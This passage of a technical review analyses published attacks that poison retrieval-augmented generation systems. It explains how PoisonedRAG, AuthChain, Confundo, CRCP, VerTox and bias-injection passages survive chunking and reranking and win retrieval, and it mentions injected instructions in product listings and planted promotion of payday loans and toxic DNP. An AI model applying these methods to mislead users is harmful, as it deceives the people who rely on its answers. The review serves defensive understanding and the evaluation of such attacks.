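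AuthChain's result also suggests that splitting a passage doesn't always ruin it. The attack surrounds the false answer with supporting evidence and appeals to authority. Its passages average 115 words, or about 150 tokens, so the splitter must have cut most of them to fit 128-token chunks. AuthChain still did better than the other three older attacks. Hu and colleagues note that most of the attacks, though not PoisonedRAG, repeat the question together with the false answer. A fragment of such a passage can still contain both.

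Besides the loss from chunking, the older attacks in that study lost a further 40–50% when users worded the question differently from what the attacker had expected.

### An attack that lost nothing

Chen and colleagues tested a new attack that aims to promote a product or practice whenever someone asks for advice on a topic, instead of planting a false answer to one question. Their examples include payday loans for people managing debt and DNP, a toxic chemical, for people trying to lose weight. The attacker plants 40 or 60 documents per topic.

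These documents are arranged to exploit the links in an HNSW index. Most are "satellites", each addressing a different group of likely questions. Two to four "hubs" cover the whole topic and resemble many of the satellites. Because the index links similar items, a search that reaches one planted document can easily go on to others. All of them promote the same thing for the same reason, so several retrieved together look like independent confirmation.

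The links help most when the index searches only a small part of the collection. In a collection of two million documents, with the smallest search budget tested, the attack with hubs got at least one of its 40 documents retrieved for 65.9% of questions, compared with 56.3% for an attack made only of satellites. With a large search budget, the links accounted for less than one percentage point of the advantage.

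Splitting did not weaken this attack, as the previous section described, but the test was mild because the planted documents were short compared with the 512-token chunks. Chen and colleagues report that hubs average 223–230 words and estimate their length at 430–500 tokens, so a hub generally fits into one chunk. They estimate the satellites, which average 318 words, at 580–650 tokens, which would split each into two chunks, with about 80–90% of the text in the first. These estimates look high. By Microsoft's rule of thumb of roughly three words to four tokens, 318 words are about 420 tokens, and most satellites would not be split. Technical vocabulary takes more tokens per word, so the true figure may lie somewhere in between.

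Planting several documents also helps an attack survive splitting. In a collection of 500,000 unsplit documents, planted ones filled all five places in the prompt for 35.4% of questions, so the attack could lose a few passages to the splitter and still succeed.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. Nie and colleagues measure their chunk sizes of 128, 256 and 512 in characters, while Azure, Google and LlamaIndex measure theirs in tokens. At about four characters per token, the study's largest chunks hold about 128 tokens, a quarter of what Azure recommends and an eighth of LlamaIndex's default. The smallest hold about 32 tokens, or one long sentence. A reader who equates the paper's 512 with a vendor's 512 could conclude that ordinary chunking stops these attacks, even though the vendor's chunks are about four times as large.

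The table converts the four setups to tokens and shows how many pieces each would split a 2,000-character document (about the length of a satellite) into. It assumes no overlap for the first two rows.

| Study | Chunk size as stated | Approximate tokens | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 128–512 characters | 32–128 | 4–16 |
| Hu and colleagues | 128 tokens | 128 | 4 |
| De Stefano and colleagues | 1,000 characters | 250 | 3 |
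| Chen and colleagues | 512 tokens | 512 | 1 |

The two studies that report steep losses used the smallest chunks, 512 characters in one and 128 tokens in the other, which are about the same size. The study that found no loss used the largest chunks. Larger chunks also tended to help the older attacks within single experiments. Their SRR rose with chunk size, and Hu and colleagues saw some of them recover as chunks grew.

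Chunk size alone can't explain whether these attacks survive, though. De Stefano and colleagues tested chunks of about 100 to 450 tokens and saw little change. Their planted documents stayed on the subject of the question throughout, so several chunks from one document could match the question at any of these sizes. The attack was much less effective when the trigger was far from the false claim, so the attacker's arrangement of the text also matters.

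Document length matters at least as much. Hu and colleagues reproduce a PoisonedRAG passage of about 170 characters, which would fit into a single 256-character chunk even with a question added. A document that fits into one chunk has an SRR of 1, so the median of about 0.7 at 512 characters means that at least half of the PoisonedRAG documents in the study by Nie and colleagues were longer than 512 characters. If an attacker submits a passage as short as the one in Hu and colleagues as its own document, it stays whole in every published setting, so splitting offers no protection against it. The steep losses in the retest are weak evidence of how such a passage would fare.

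The same short passage is easier to disrupt inside a longer document. By the containment formula, a 40-token passage at a random position stays whole 70% of the time with 128-token chunks and no overlap. Even then, the rest of the page supplies two thirds of the chunk's text. Hu and colleagues tested a similar situation, which resembles that of an attacker who can edit part of a page or post a comment below it. The attackers in the other studies mostly add entire documents.

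Attacks can also lose effectiveness in parts of the pipeline unrelated to splitting. Chen and colleagues adapted PoisonedRAG to their own goal and tested it on whole documents. It reached the prompt for every question it was prepared for. For new questions on the same topic, it did so 90.8% of the time in a collection of 10,000 documents but only 9.6% of the time in one of 100,000, because more legitimate documents competed for the same places. With 40 planted documents among two million, its success rate with Llama 3.1-8B was 0.02%.

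Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, found comparable losses in a product search system that did no chunking. They retested seven prompt-injection attacks in which a seller adds text to a product listing so that a language model will recommend the product. Earlier researchers had put the altered listing directly into the model's context, but Yin and colleagues put it in the catalogue, so it had to pass a retriever and a reranker first.

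One attack adds a fixed instruction to a product listing, telling the model to disregard its task. It succeeded in about 44% of cases when the researchers placed the listing among the retrieved candidates by hand, but in only about 15% when the retriever had to find it. The added instruction weakened the listing's match to the shopper's query, and 40% of the altered listings never reached the reranker. Three attacks written by a language model kept the listing relevant to the query and succeeded in 40–54% of cases. One of them did slightly better in the full pipeline than with hand placement because its text repeats the shopper's query, which made the retriever more likely to select the listing.

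Three gradient-based attacks succeeded in less than 2% of cases on average, which Yin and colleagues describe as a collapse. The attacks also succeeded in only 0.5–2.5% of cases when the researchers placed the listings among the reranker's candidates by hand, so the retriever in this system could have stopped very few attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

The four chunking studies also differ in their use of a reranker, which Nie and colleagues added together with chunking. The reranker alone is unlikely to explain the collapse, because Hu and colleagues found that reranking had little effect on the older attacks. It may matter more with very small chunks, when a fragment can match the question but contain too little information to look like an answer.

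The experiments suggest that an attack loses the most effectiveness when the planted text is longer than a chunk and depends on parts that lie far apart, or when it makes up only a small part of someone else's page. Attacks seem to lose little when each planted document fits into one or two chunks and sticks to its subject. The published default chunk sizes, measured in tokens, are large enough to put many planted documents in this second group. No experiment here tests this directly by taking one set of planted documents, varying their length and the chunk size in tokens, and adding the reranker as a separate step.

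### The models behind the results

The answering models are older than most of the papers, and none came out in 2026. De Stefano and colleagues used Llama 2 and 3, GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models in the 2026 studies range from LLaMA-2-7B and Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B, but ran the chunking test only on the Llama model. Yin and colleagues used only Qwen3-8B.

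The choice of answering model matters less for whether an attack passage survives chunking and is retrieved than for whether it changes the answer. A splitter cuts a passage in the same places whichever model answers the question, and SRR and retrieval success rates don't involve that model. Those results carry over to a system with a newer model as long as the chunk settings, embedding model and collection are similar. Whether the model accepts a false claim, detects that another passage contradicts it or follows a planted instruction can change with every release.

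The evidence on how much the model matters is mixed. In Nie and colleagues' full pipeline, PoisonedRAG's success rate varied by less than five percentage points across six very different models and three datasets. We would expect so little variation if most of the planted text never reached the prompt. But the rate also varied by less than ten points with whole documents, where the models did see the text, which is unusually uniform.

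*DenialRAG* (2026), by contrast, reports that the most successful attack varies by model. It compares five attacks that each use a single planted document, on eight models from four vendors. Its new attack names the correct answer, denies it and offers an explanation for the false one. This attack had the highest success rate on all three datasets with Mistral-7B, but other attacks did better against some of the other models. The ranking of attacks on one model is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on another, and a success rate for GPT-4o or Llama 3-8B can't replace a test of the model a builder uses.

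## How can text be made to work wherever it is cut?

An attacker who does not know a system's chunk settings can simulate many possible cuts and keep the wording that works best across them. Two attacks from 2026 do this: Confundo, by Hu and colleagues, and Chunk-aware and Rerank-Consistent Poisoning (CRCP), by Nie and colleagues. Both did far better in full pipelines than the older attacks, although some of the published figures for CRCP contradict each other.

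### Optimising over random cuts

The idea comes from image recognition. Researchers had found small changes to a picture that make a classifier mislabel it, but the effect often disappeared when the picture was photographed from another angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by simulating changes of view during optimisation. At each step, their program rotated, shifted, brightened or darkened the picture at random, then adjusted it to make the wrong label more likely on average. They called the method "expectation over transformation", after the statistical term for an average over random outcomes. On 1,000 test images, the classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen in 96.4% of random views. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

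With planted text, the splitter takes the place of the camera. Let *x* be the text and φ a way of cutting it, which the program picks at random from those a real system might use. The attacker looks for the text with the highest value of

average over φ of score(φ(*x*))

where φ(*x*) is the resulting set of chunks and the score estimates how well they serve the attack. Pasquini and colleagues had taken a step in this direction in 2024 by inserting their instruction at random places in other text during optimisation, but they did not simulate the cuts.

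Confundo gives a set of chunks the score of its best chunk, because one good chunk in the prompt may be enough. CRCP instead adds up the scores of all the chunks, which pushes every part of the document to match the question.

### Why the resulting text is short and repetitive

A single cut in a 40-token passage can fall in any of the 39 gaps between tokens. If it takes all 40 tokens to state the claim, every cut breaks it. If one 12-token sentence states the whole claim, only a cut in one of the 11 gaps inside that sentence breaks it, so a random cut does so 28% of the time. If two separate 12-token sentences each state the whole claim, a single cut cannot break both. In general, if a passage contains *n* + 1 separate copies of a claim, at least one survives any *n* cuts.

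Repeating text works only if each copy makes sense on its own. The sentence "It never needs cleaning" is useless to the attacker if the word "filter" is in the previous chunk, so the attacker has to name the subject in every copy.

Repeating a claim helps more when chunks are small. With 128-token chunks and no overlap, a 12-token sentence stays whole 91% of the time, compared with 70% for a 40-token passage. Shortening the claim therefore adds 21 percentage points, and a second copy can add at most another 9. With 32-token chunks, the 12-token sentence stays whole only 66% of the time, so a second copy helps more. With Azure's recommended settings, short texts stay whole anyway, so preparing them for cuts gains nothing. This fits the findings of Chen and colleagues, who had not optimised their documents over cuts and saw no loss.

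Even a repetitive text loses some similarity to the question when a chunk boundary cuts it. In the toy model of dilution, splitting a 40-token passage evenly between two 128-token chunks lowers the similarity from 0.52 to 0.35, because each half makes up a smaller share of its chunk.

Preparing for more cuts also takes more space. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally required a larger change to the image. In a text of fixed length, each copy has to be shorter. An attacker with 40 tokens can fit two copies of 20 tokens, which leaves at least one intact after one cut, or four copies of 10, which leaves at least one intact after three. Ten tokens may hold a false claim and its subject, but they leave no room for evidence that would make the claim convincing.

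An attacker who makes a text compact and repetitive so that it survives the splitter also tends to improve its chances of retrieval. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of documents that differed in one respect, using 250 questions for each comparison. The retrievers gave higher scores to shorter documents, to documents that repeated the name in the question and to those that spelled it as the question did. In the hardest test, one document had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences, while the other repeated the name but did not contain the answer. Each of the eight retrievers gave the higher score to the document without the answer in at least 92% of cases.

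### Confundo

Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who, for each target question, hides one short text with a false answer in a longer document. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters writes these texts. It does this poorly without training, so Hu and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts, a program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to write texts like those that scored high.

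The score, called the reward *R*, has several parts. One measures how well the text matches the question, by shared words and average similarity under three public embedding models. Another checks whether a second small model gives the false answer when the planted text is its only source. The remaining parts repeat these checks with reworded questions and favour fluent writing.

To simulate the splitter, the program cuts each text at a random point, scores the two fragments separately and uses the better score:

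reward = max(*R*(prefix), *R*(suffix))

Suppose a text makes its false claim only in the last sentence. A cut through that sentence leaves a prefix without the claim and a suffix with only part of it, so both fragments score badly. Training on many random cuts therefore favours texts in which at least one side works wherever the cut falls. The paper's 20-word sample text fits this pattern, with the false answer at the beginning, middle and end, and the whole claim in two of its three sentences.

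A single cut is a reasonable model here because a text of at most 40 tokens can cross only one boundary when chunks are 128 tokens long and do not overlap. A text longer than the chunks could cross two or more boundaries, which the training does not cover.

The main test used 128-token chunks, three retrieved chunks and one planted text per question. Confundo's ASR on the Harry Potter questions was 88% with both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3-8B. AuthChain reached 54% with the Llama model, using texts almost four times as long. Across a wider set of answering models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Confundo's ASR ranged from 86% to 92%. Lengthening the texts beyond 40 tokens did not raise the ASR further, and planting several texts per question raised it only marginally.

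The same training works for other aims if the reward changes. On controversial questions, for instance, Confundo raised Qwen3-8B's share of negative answers from 6% to 60%.

Hu and colleagues also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to see how much it contributes:

| Version | Retrieval rate | ASR, Qwen3-8B | ASR, Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 88% | 88% |
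| Without the pipeline term | 91% | 62% | 59% |
| Without the retrieval term | 66% | 53% | 61% |
| Without the generation term | 5% | 9% | 6% |
| Without the fluency term | 93% | 77% | 72% |

The pipeline term is presumably the random splitting, though Hu and colleagues do not define the label and it might also cover the reworded questions. Without it, the ASR fell by 26 points with one model and 29 with the other. Most of that loss came after retrieval. The lower retrieval rate alone would have reduced the ASR to about 80% (0.91 × 88%). The other 18 to 21 points come from texts that reached the prompt but did not produce the false answer, as one would expect from fragments that match the question but lack the claim.

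The total loss is close to what the containment formula predicts. A 40-token text has a 0.695 chance of staying whole. If texts written without the pipeline term worked as well as the others when whole and never worked when cut, their ASR would be 0.695 × 88% = 61%. The close match may be partly luck, because a cut near one end of a text should do little harm, and Hu and colleagues do not say whether their chunks overlapped.

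In the row without the generation term, Qwen3-8B's ASR (9%) is higher than its retrieval rate (5%), so for at least 4% of the questions the system gave the attacker's answer with no planted text in the prompt. A few points of any ASR in this experiment may therefore be ordinary mistakes by the model.

Confundo's success rate declined slightly as the chunks grew. Hu and colleagues explain that larger chunks are less likely to split the text but dilute it more. The training accounts for splitting but not dilution, because the program scores each text or fragment alone, without the surrounding page. The decline was much milder than the toy model suggests, perhaps because larger chunks also dilute legitimate answers, so a planted text can keep its rank even though its similarity falls.

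Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) report much lower success rates in *Cordon-MAS*. For each question, they placed one document, which they describe as optimised with Confundo, directly among the ten retrieved passages. With no defence and DeepSeek-Chat as the answering model, the ASR averaged 27.5% over five datasets and ranged from 8% to 62%. Splitting cannot explain the gap, because the planted document skipped the splitter and was always in the prompt. However, the prompt held ten passages instead of three, so the document had more to compete with. The scoring was also stricter. Hu and colleagues counted a success whenever the response contained the false answer, while here another language model had to judge that the response endorsed it. These differences mean the test is not a replication, but its results are a reason not to expect 88% from other systems.

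### CRCP

Nie and colleagues assume an attacker who writes the whole document. A language model drafts a passage that gives the false answer, and an optimisation program then replaces individual tokens over many rounds. In each round, the program cuts the document in several ways, scores every chunk and looks for replacements that raise the total. The score has four terms:

score = λ₁ × retrieval + λ₂ × reranking + λ₃ × coherence − λ₄ × boundary

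The λs are weights that default to 1.0, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3. The retrieval term is the similarity between chunk and question, averaged over the chunking policies. The reranking term is a reranker's score for the chunk.

The third term, "coherence", averages the similarity between the question and the contextual embedding of each word in the chunk. The name is misleading because the term measures how much of the chunk is about the question, not whether its sentences follow from one another. A chunk with a high value contains little unrelated text, so this term counteracts dilution.

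For the boundary term, the program moves the edges of a chunk by a random distance and measures how much its similarity to the question changes:

boundary = average of |similarity before the shift − similarity after it|

If a shift lowers a chunk's similarity from 0.8 to 0.5, the boundary term is 0.3, and at the default weight this lowers the score by 0.09. This penalty would be useless alone, because a chunk that is equally irrelevant before and after the shift has a boundary term of zero. The program also needs the retrieval term to keep chunks relevant.

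CRCP optimises the chunks to reach the prompt and relies on the draft to make the false answer convincing. Unlike Confundo's, its objective has no term for the answering model's response.

The optimised documents retained most of their match to the question after being split. Their median Signal Retention Rate (SRR) was 0.81 with 128-character chunks and 0.95 with 512-character chunks, compared with about 0.3 and 0.7 for the older attacks. In the full pipeline, CRCP's ASR was between 89% and 96% for every combination of six answering models and three datasets.

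Nie and colleagues then varied the chunk size and tried late chunking, in which each chunk's embedding reflects the surrounding text. Each range in the table covers three retrievers, two rerankers, six answering models and three datasets.

| Chunk size | Approximate tokens | ASR, chunks embedded separately | ASR, late chunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 characters | 32 | 80–86% | 70–77% |
| 256 characters | 64 | 80–89% | 80–86% |
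| 512 characters | 128 | 88–94% | 87–94% |

CRCP did better with larger chunks, while Confundo did slightly worse, probably because of the text that fills the rest of the chunk. Confundo's short text sits in a document about something else, so a larger chunk adds unrelated material. In CRCP, the attacker also wrote the surrounding text, so a larger chunk adds more material relevant to the question.

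Late chunking lowered the ASR by about 10 points with the smallest chunks and made almost no difference with the largest. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to the document's context diluting each chunk. This explanation is a little surprising, given that the whole document is about the question. The drop may also have occurred because the program had optimised the text by scoring each chunk separately, without late chunking.

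Nie and colleagues do not say which chunk sizes they used during the optimisation. If they used the same three as in the test, the results do not show that the documents work at sizes the attacker had not prepared for. The largest chunks are also small by vendors' standards, though a document that works in small pieces will probably work in larger ones.

### Conflicting figures for CRCP

The CRCP paper also has an ablation, but its text and its table disagree. The text calls the reranking term the most important and says that removing the coherence term costs 19 points and removing the boundary term 11. The table, for Natural Questions with GPT-4o, gives much larger losses:

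| Version | ASR | Loss according to the table | Loss according to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92% | | |
| Without reranking | 56% | 36 points | 36 points |
| Without coherence | 43% | 49 points | 19 points |
| Without boundary | 61% | 31 points | 11 points |
| Retrieval only | 14% | 78 points | 78 points |

According to the table, coherence matters most. The terms rank in the same order with LLaMA-2-7B, so the disagreement does not come from a single misprinted number.

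A separate test of the weights has similar problems. Nie and colleagues write that the ASR stays at 91.5% or more when the reranking weight is between 1.0 and 3.0, but their table gives 71.6% at 1.0. At a weight of 0.5, the ASR is 45.7%, lower than the 56% they report with no reranking term. It is hard to see why adding a weak reranking term would lower the ASR. Random variation is an unlikely explanation because they report a standard deviation below 1.2% between runs.

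The order of importance of the terms is therefore unknown. In both sets of figures, though, every term helps, and removing the boundary term lowers performance by at least 11 points. In both, the version with only the retrieval term also did about as badly as PoisonedRAG in the same pipeline (13%). The retrieval term already averages over different ways of chunking, but this did little good when similarity to the question was the only goal, because the chunks also had to score well as answers with a reranker.

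The ablation does not test the draft before optimisation. The drafting model was already told to write a self-contained passage that answers the question directly. Such a passage might survive splitting fairly well as written, and optimising it for similarity alone might even have made it worse. Without that baseline, we cannot tell how much of the 92% comes from the token replacements and how much from the way the draft was written.

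### What each attacker must know and compute

Neither attacker needs to know the target's chunk settings, so keeping those settings secret offers little protection against these methods. The attackers differ more in the models they need and the work each new text takes.

Confundo requires the least knowledge. The attacker has no access to the target system and never queries it. All training takes place on public models, which can be much smaller than the target's. When a model with 0.6 billion parameters stood in for the answering model during training, the resulting texts still worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker needs to know the questions but not their exact wording, since rewording them lowered the attack success rate by only 7%.

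The attacker's main effort is training the text-writing model, which they can then reuse for many questions. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the attack success rate was 83% for questions used in training and 74% for new ones. A model trained only on Harry Potter questions reached 78% on the same new questions. After training, each additional text takes one short run of a small model.

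CRCP's attacker also cannot see the target's model weights, but in the main setting can calculate gradients through open models from the same architecture family. Nie and colleagues also describe a weaker attacker who sees only a reranker's scores and estimates the gradients by trying token changes. When no matching reranker was available, they found that one trained on a public dataset was good enough.

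The optimisation starts from scratch for each document. If the program simulates chunks of 128, 256 and 512 characters, a 2,000-character document gives 16 + 8 + 4 = 28 chunks. Each round requires 28 reranker scores and 56 embeddings per question, and 28 of the embeddings are for the shifted chunks. Nie and colleagues do not report how many rounds they ran or how long the optimisation took.

An attacker can also learn from the target system. *RIPRAG* (2025), an earlier attack, also trains a small language model by reinforcement learning, but bases part of the reward on the target's responses. Those responses reflect whatever the real splitter, retriever and reranker do to the text, so the attacker doesn't have to simulate any of them. But the attacker needs repeated access to the target during training, which gives the target's operator a chance to notice the attempts.

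## What makes a planted chunk win selection?

A retriever ranks chunks against one another, so no score guarantees a place in the prompt. With *k* = 5, a chunk gets in if fewer than five others score higher. Suppose a planted chunk about the heat pump's filter has a similarity of 0.70 to the tenant's question. If the fifth-best honest chunk scores 0.66, the planted one gets in. If the owner then adds a thorough maintenance guide and five honest chunks score above 0.70, the planted one stays out. Attacks are therefore easiest on questions that the collection answers badly or not at all.

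### What the scores reward

Retrievers respond only weakly to whether a text contains the answer. Fayyaz and colleagues compared documents whose first sentence contained the answer with documents whose first sentence only named the subject of the question. Most retrievers scored the first kind higher, but the original version of Contriever, a popular model, scored the second kind higher. The effect was often smaller than that of brevity, position or exact spelling.

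In a variant of their hardest test, the same researchers added a false answer to the short document that repeats the subject's name. Every retriever ranked it above the document with the true answer in every case. The comparison favours the attacker, but in long pages the answer is often surrounded by unrelated text. GPT-4o answered 94% of the questions correctly when it had the document with the true answer. It did worse with the false answer than with no document.

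Attackers can also train a model to write text that wins selection. *VerTox* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning on small language models of roughly 0.6 to 2 billion parameters. For each question, the model receives the honest document that currently ranks first and writes a rival to it. The reward rises as the rival's similarity to the question approaches and then exceeds the honest document's, and as the rival contradicts that document more. A penalty discourages copying the question.

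Huang and colleagues used a single, fairly weak embedding model for training. They then added one planted document per question to eight test collections and checked how often it ranked first under other embedding models. For comparison, they gave the same task to an untrained model with 8 billion parameters.

| Ranking model | Type | Untrained writer | Trained writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | Embeddings | 54% | 74–82% |
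| Cohere | Embeddings, commercial | 66% | 84–89% |
| RepLLaMA | Embeddings from a large language model | 55% | 80–84% |
| SPLADE | Weighted terms | 62% | 78–85% |
| RankLLaMA | Reranker | 49% | 58–68% |

Even the untrained writer took first place about half the time. It had seen the document it needed to beat, which an attacker can do with a public search engine but usually not with a company's internal collection. The reranker was the hardest to beat, but trained writers still beat it on more than half of the questions.

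The attack failed more often when the honest document answered the question directly and concisely, because that left little room for a better match. Nie and colleagues similarly describe rerankers as ranking passages higher when they answer the question explicitly and make sense on their own. Good technical writers aim for the same qualities, since a tenant who sees only one chunk of the heat pump guide needs it to name the filter and give the interval. An attacker can meet the same standard with a false interval. The ranking models here score relevance, and a false answer can be as relevant as a true one.

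### When a reranker removes text and when it only reorders it

Results for Confundo and CRCP, the two attacks designed to survive splitting, seem to conflict on how much rerankers matter. When Hu and colleagues added a reranker to the pipeline, Confundo's ASR fell only from 88% to 78%, and that of AuthChain, an older attack, went from 54% to 55%. CRCP's ASR fell from 92% to 56% when Nie and colleagues removed the reranking term from its optimisation.

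These rerankers served different purposes. Hu and colleagues say theirs reordered the entries already retrieved, and that it had little effect because the order hardly changes the answer. They don't mention retrieving a larger shortlist for the reranker to choose from. If the system retrieves three chunks and puts all three in the prompt, a reranker can change a planted chunk's position but cannot remove it. In that case, Confundo's 10-point loss would have to come from the new order or from chance.

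Nie and colleagues tested a pipeline in which the retriever returns *k* chunks and the reranker can discard planted text because it keeps only the best *m*. They don't give values for *k* or *m*. If the reranker keeps three chunks out of ten, as LlamaIndex recommends, a planted chunk must outscore at least seven of the other nine.

The experiments also differ in that Hu and colleagues switched the reranker on without changing the attack, while Nie and colleagues left the reranker on and changed the attack. The drop to 56% therefore measures the effect of not preparing the attack for the reranker. In a rough comparison from Nie and colleagues' results, the complete attack, CRCP, had an ASR of 93% when the system retrieved whole documents without reranking, and 92% with chunking and a reranker. A reranker that discards chunks can therefore stop many unprepared attacks, but almost none that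 an attacker has optimised against a similar model.

Confundo was not trained against a reranker, and its result does not show how well it would work against one that discards chunks. It might do well, because its training rewards texts that let a model extract the answer, and rerankers also rank such texts higher. The test by Hu and colleagues also cannot rule out the reranker as a main cause of the older attacks' collapse in the pipeline of Nie and colleagues.

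A builder can check whether a reranker filters chunks or only reorders them by counting how many enter and how many leave. If the numbers are equal, it filters nothing. Even a reranker that discards chunks can keep only what the retriever passes to it. If all ten chunks on the shortlist are planted, the three it keeps will be planted too.

### How many chunks to retrieve

Changing *k* can help either the attacker or the defender, depending on how the planted and honest chunks rank. Suppose an attacker has planted three chunks about the heat pump's filter, and the collection also holds three honest chunks with the right answer. For the tenant's question, the retriever ranks these six in the order planted, honest, planted, planted, honest, honest, followed by chunks about other parts of the pump.

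| *k* | Planted | Honest | Other | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 38% |

When only one chunk is retrieved (*k* = 1), the context contains only the false claim. Raising *k* from 2 to 3 helps the attacker because the third chunk is planted. At *k* = 8, the attacker has no more chunks to add, and the context contains all the honest evidence along with some irrelevant material.

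In the worst case, all of the attacker's *t* chunks outrank every honest one. The number of places left for honest text is then

max(0, *k* − *t*)

If the retriever selects the *k* = 5 top-ranked chunks, five planted chunks can take every place and leave no room for legitimate text. Raising *k* to 10 makes room for five more chunks, but the attacker can fill those places too by planting five more. This is easy on a public website and harder in a collection where someone approves each document. A larger *k* also uses more of the prompt's token budget.

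Retrieving more passages does not guarantee more correct answers when an attacker has planted documents. Huang and colleagues asked 100 questions with between one and ten retrieved passages, using two answering models. Without an attack, accuracy rose with the number of passages and reached 70%. With planted documents in the ranking, accuracy stayed near 30% regardless of the number of passages. Their description does not specify whether each question had one planted document or several. If there was one, up to nine legitimate passages failed to outweigh it. If there were several, retrieving more passages may have admitted more of them along with the legitimate ones.

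Hu and colleagues also report that Confundo still outperformed other attacks at larger values of *k*, when the prompt held many honest chunks. De Stefano and colleagues found no drop in false answers in their twelve-chunk configuration. Confundo's lower success in *Cordon-MAS*, with ten passages in the prompt, is weak evidence that more honest chunks make an attack less effective.

Builders usually choose both *k* and chunk size for answer quality. Hu and colleagues got the best answers with three chunks. In a system with a reranker, the number of chunks retrieved and the number kept are separate settings. Retrieving more chunks gives legitimate ones a better chance of being considered, and the prompt can stay short if the reranker keeps only a few.

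### Crowding out with one-sided passages

An attacker who fills the available places in the model's context may not need to say anything false. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, study attacks on answers to questions of opinion, such as whether a government should tighten limits on carbon emissions. The planted passages argue for one side and are meant to be accurate. They shift the answer by displacing passages that argue for the other side.

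The attacker first has a language model write eight passages with different views on the question and computes an embedding for each. Since the passages share a topic and differ mainly in their stance, the direction in which their embeddings vary most should run from one side of the debate to the other. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds that direction. A passage's position along it is its polarization score:

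PS(*d*) = **u** · E(*d*)

Here E(*d*) is the embedding of passage *d*, **u** is the unit vector in the direction of greatest variation, and the dot denotes the dot product. In a check on 350 passages, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with stance ratings by GPT-5.2. The attacker picks the passage with the most extreme score and has the language model write ten more that take the same position with different arguments and wording. The attacker needs no knowledge of the subject or of the documents already in the collection.

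Wu and Saxena tested this on 452 controversial questions and a collection of 4,662 Wikipedia pages. They planted one, five or ten passages per question, and the system put five passages in the prompt. Without an attack, the average share of relevant honest passages in the top five (their Recall@5) was 0.64. A single planted passage cut it by 15%, to about 0.54. Ten cut it by 98%, to about 0.01, so planted text took nearly every place. The slant of the planted passages carried over into the answers of all three models tested, including GPT-4.1, even though the prompt told the models to think critically.

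Document length favored the planted passages. Many of the Wikipedia articles were longer than 10,000 tokens, and the system appears to have indexed them whole. Each planted passage was a short article written for the question, so dilution affected it much less. Between 88% and 90% of the planted passages matched the question better than every genuine one did. In a system that splits its pages, the genuine passages would be shorter and more focused, and the planted ones would probably displace fewer of them.

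Some retrievers reduce redundancy by penalizing candidates that resemble passages already selected. Two such methods greatly reduced the number of planted passages, but in the worst case the system still retrieved almost as many planted passages as relevant honest ones. With these methods, the system also retrieved 42–65% fewer relevant honest passages than the unattacked baseline. Varied wording helps the attacker because passages with the same stance can look different enough to count as diverse.

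It is less certain that the planted passages were true. An automatic fact-checker could not judge about 68% of their sentences for lack of information, compared with 71% for honest passages. Of the sentences it could judge, it supported 73–79% in planted passages and 63% in honest ones, so it confirmed only about a quarter of all planted sentences. The lower figure for honest Wikipedia text suggests that the checker makes many mistakes. Wu and Saxena write that they designed their prompt to keep the passages accurate, but the version in their appendix instructs the model to write a persuasive article with a given stance and does not mention accuracy. The experiment shows that one-sided text can crowd out other views and that this fact-checker would not have caught it. Whether strictly accurate text would do equally well remains untested, though a similarity score would not penalize accuracy.

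### One document with its own evidence

AuthChain, by contrast, relies on a single document that has to prevail against several genuine ones. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes the attack, identifies two obstacles. Models tend to favor answers that several retrieved documents share, and answers that agree with what they learned in training.

The attack uses a language model in three stages. The first identifies what the question asks for, the people or things it names, and how they are related, then drafts a passage with the false answer. In the second, one model call checks whether the draft covers every item and relation, and another fills any gaps. This stage took only 1.3 rounds of revision on average and produces a "chain of evidence", a passage that contains every step from the question to the answer. The third stage adds support from a suitable institution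 and a recent date, to suggest that the passage is more current than the model's training data.

A planted document has an advantage on a multi-part question when it contains every fact needed for the answer. Suppose a tenant asks how often to clean the filter of the model installed in a certain building. One honest document may say which model the building has, and another may give the cleaning interval for that model. The planted document gives both, so it matches more of the question than either honest document, and the language model doesn't have to combine sources.

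Chang and colleagues tested AuthChain on 100 questions from each of three datasets, without splitting documents into chunks. Each question came with five retrieved documents, which included the planted one only if it ranked high enough. An attack counted as a success if the model's response contained the false answer, even if it also contained the correct one. Averaged over six models, the attack success rate was 87% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. It was 82% on MS MARCO, a set of real web searches, and 78% on Natural Questions.

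The separate parts of the document helped in different ways:

| Planted document | Retrieved, MS MARCO | ASR, MS MARCO | Retrieved, Natural Questions | ASR, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence chain only | 89% | 57% | 93% | 62% |
| Authority only | 68% | 58% | 65% | 55% |
| Both (AuthChain) | 91% | 82% | 94% | 78% |
| PoisonedRAG | 93% | 45% | 97% | 56% |

Dividing each ASR by the retrieval rate gives a rough estimate of how often a document succeeded once it was in the prompt. The chain alone succeeded about 65% of the time and the authority text about 85%, but the authority text often wasn't retrieved, while the chain usually was. On both datasets, PoisonedRAG had the best retrieval rate but the lowest success once retrieved, at 48% and 58%. Part of AuthChain's advantage may come from length, because it joins the two texts and so has more room to repeat its answer.

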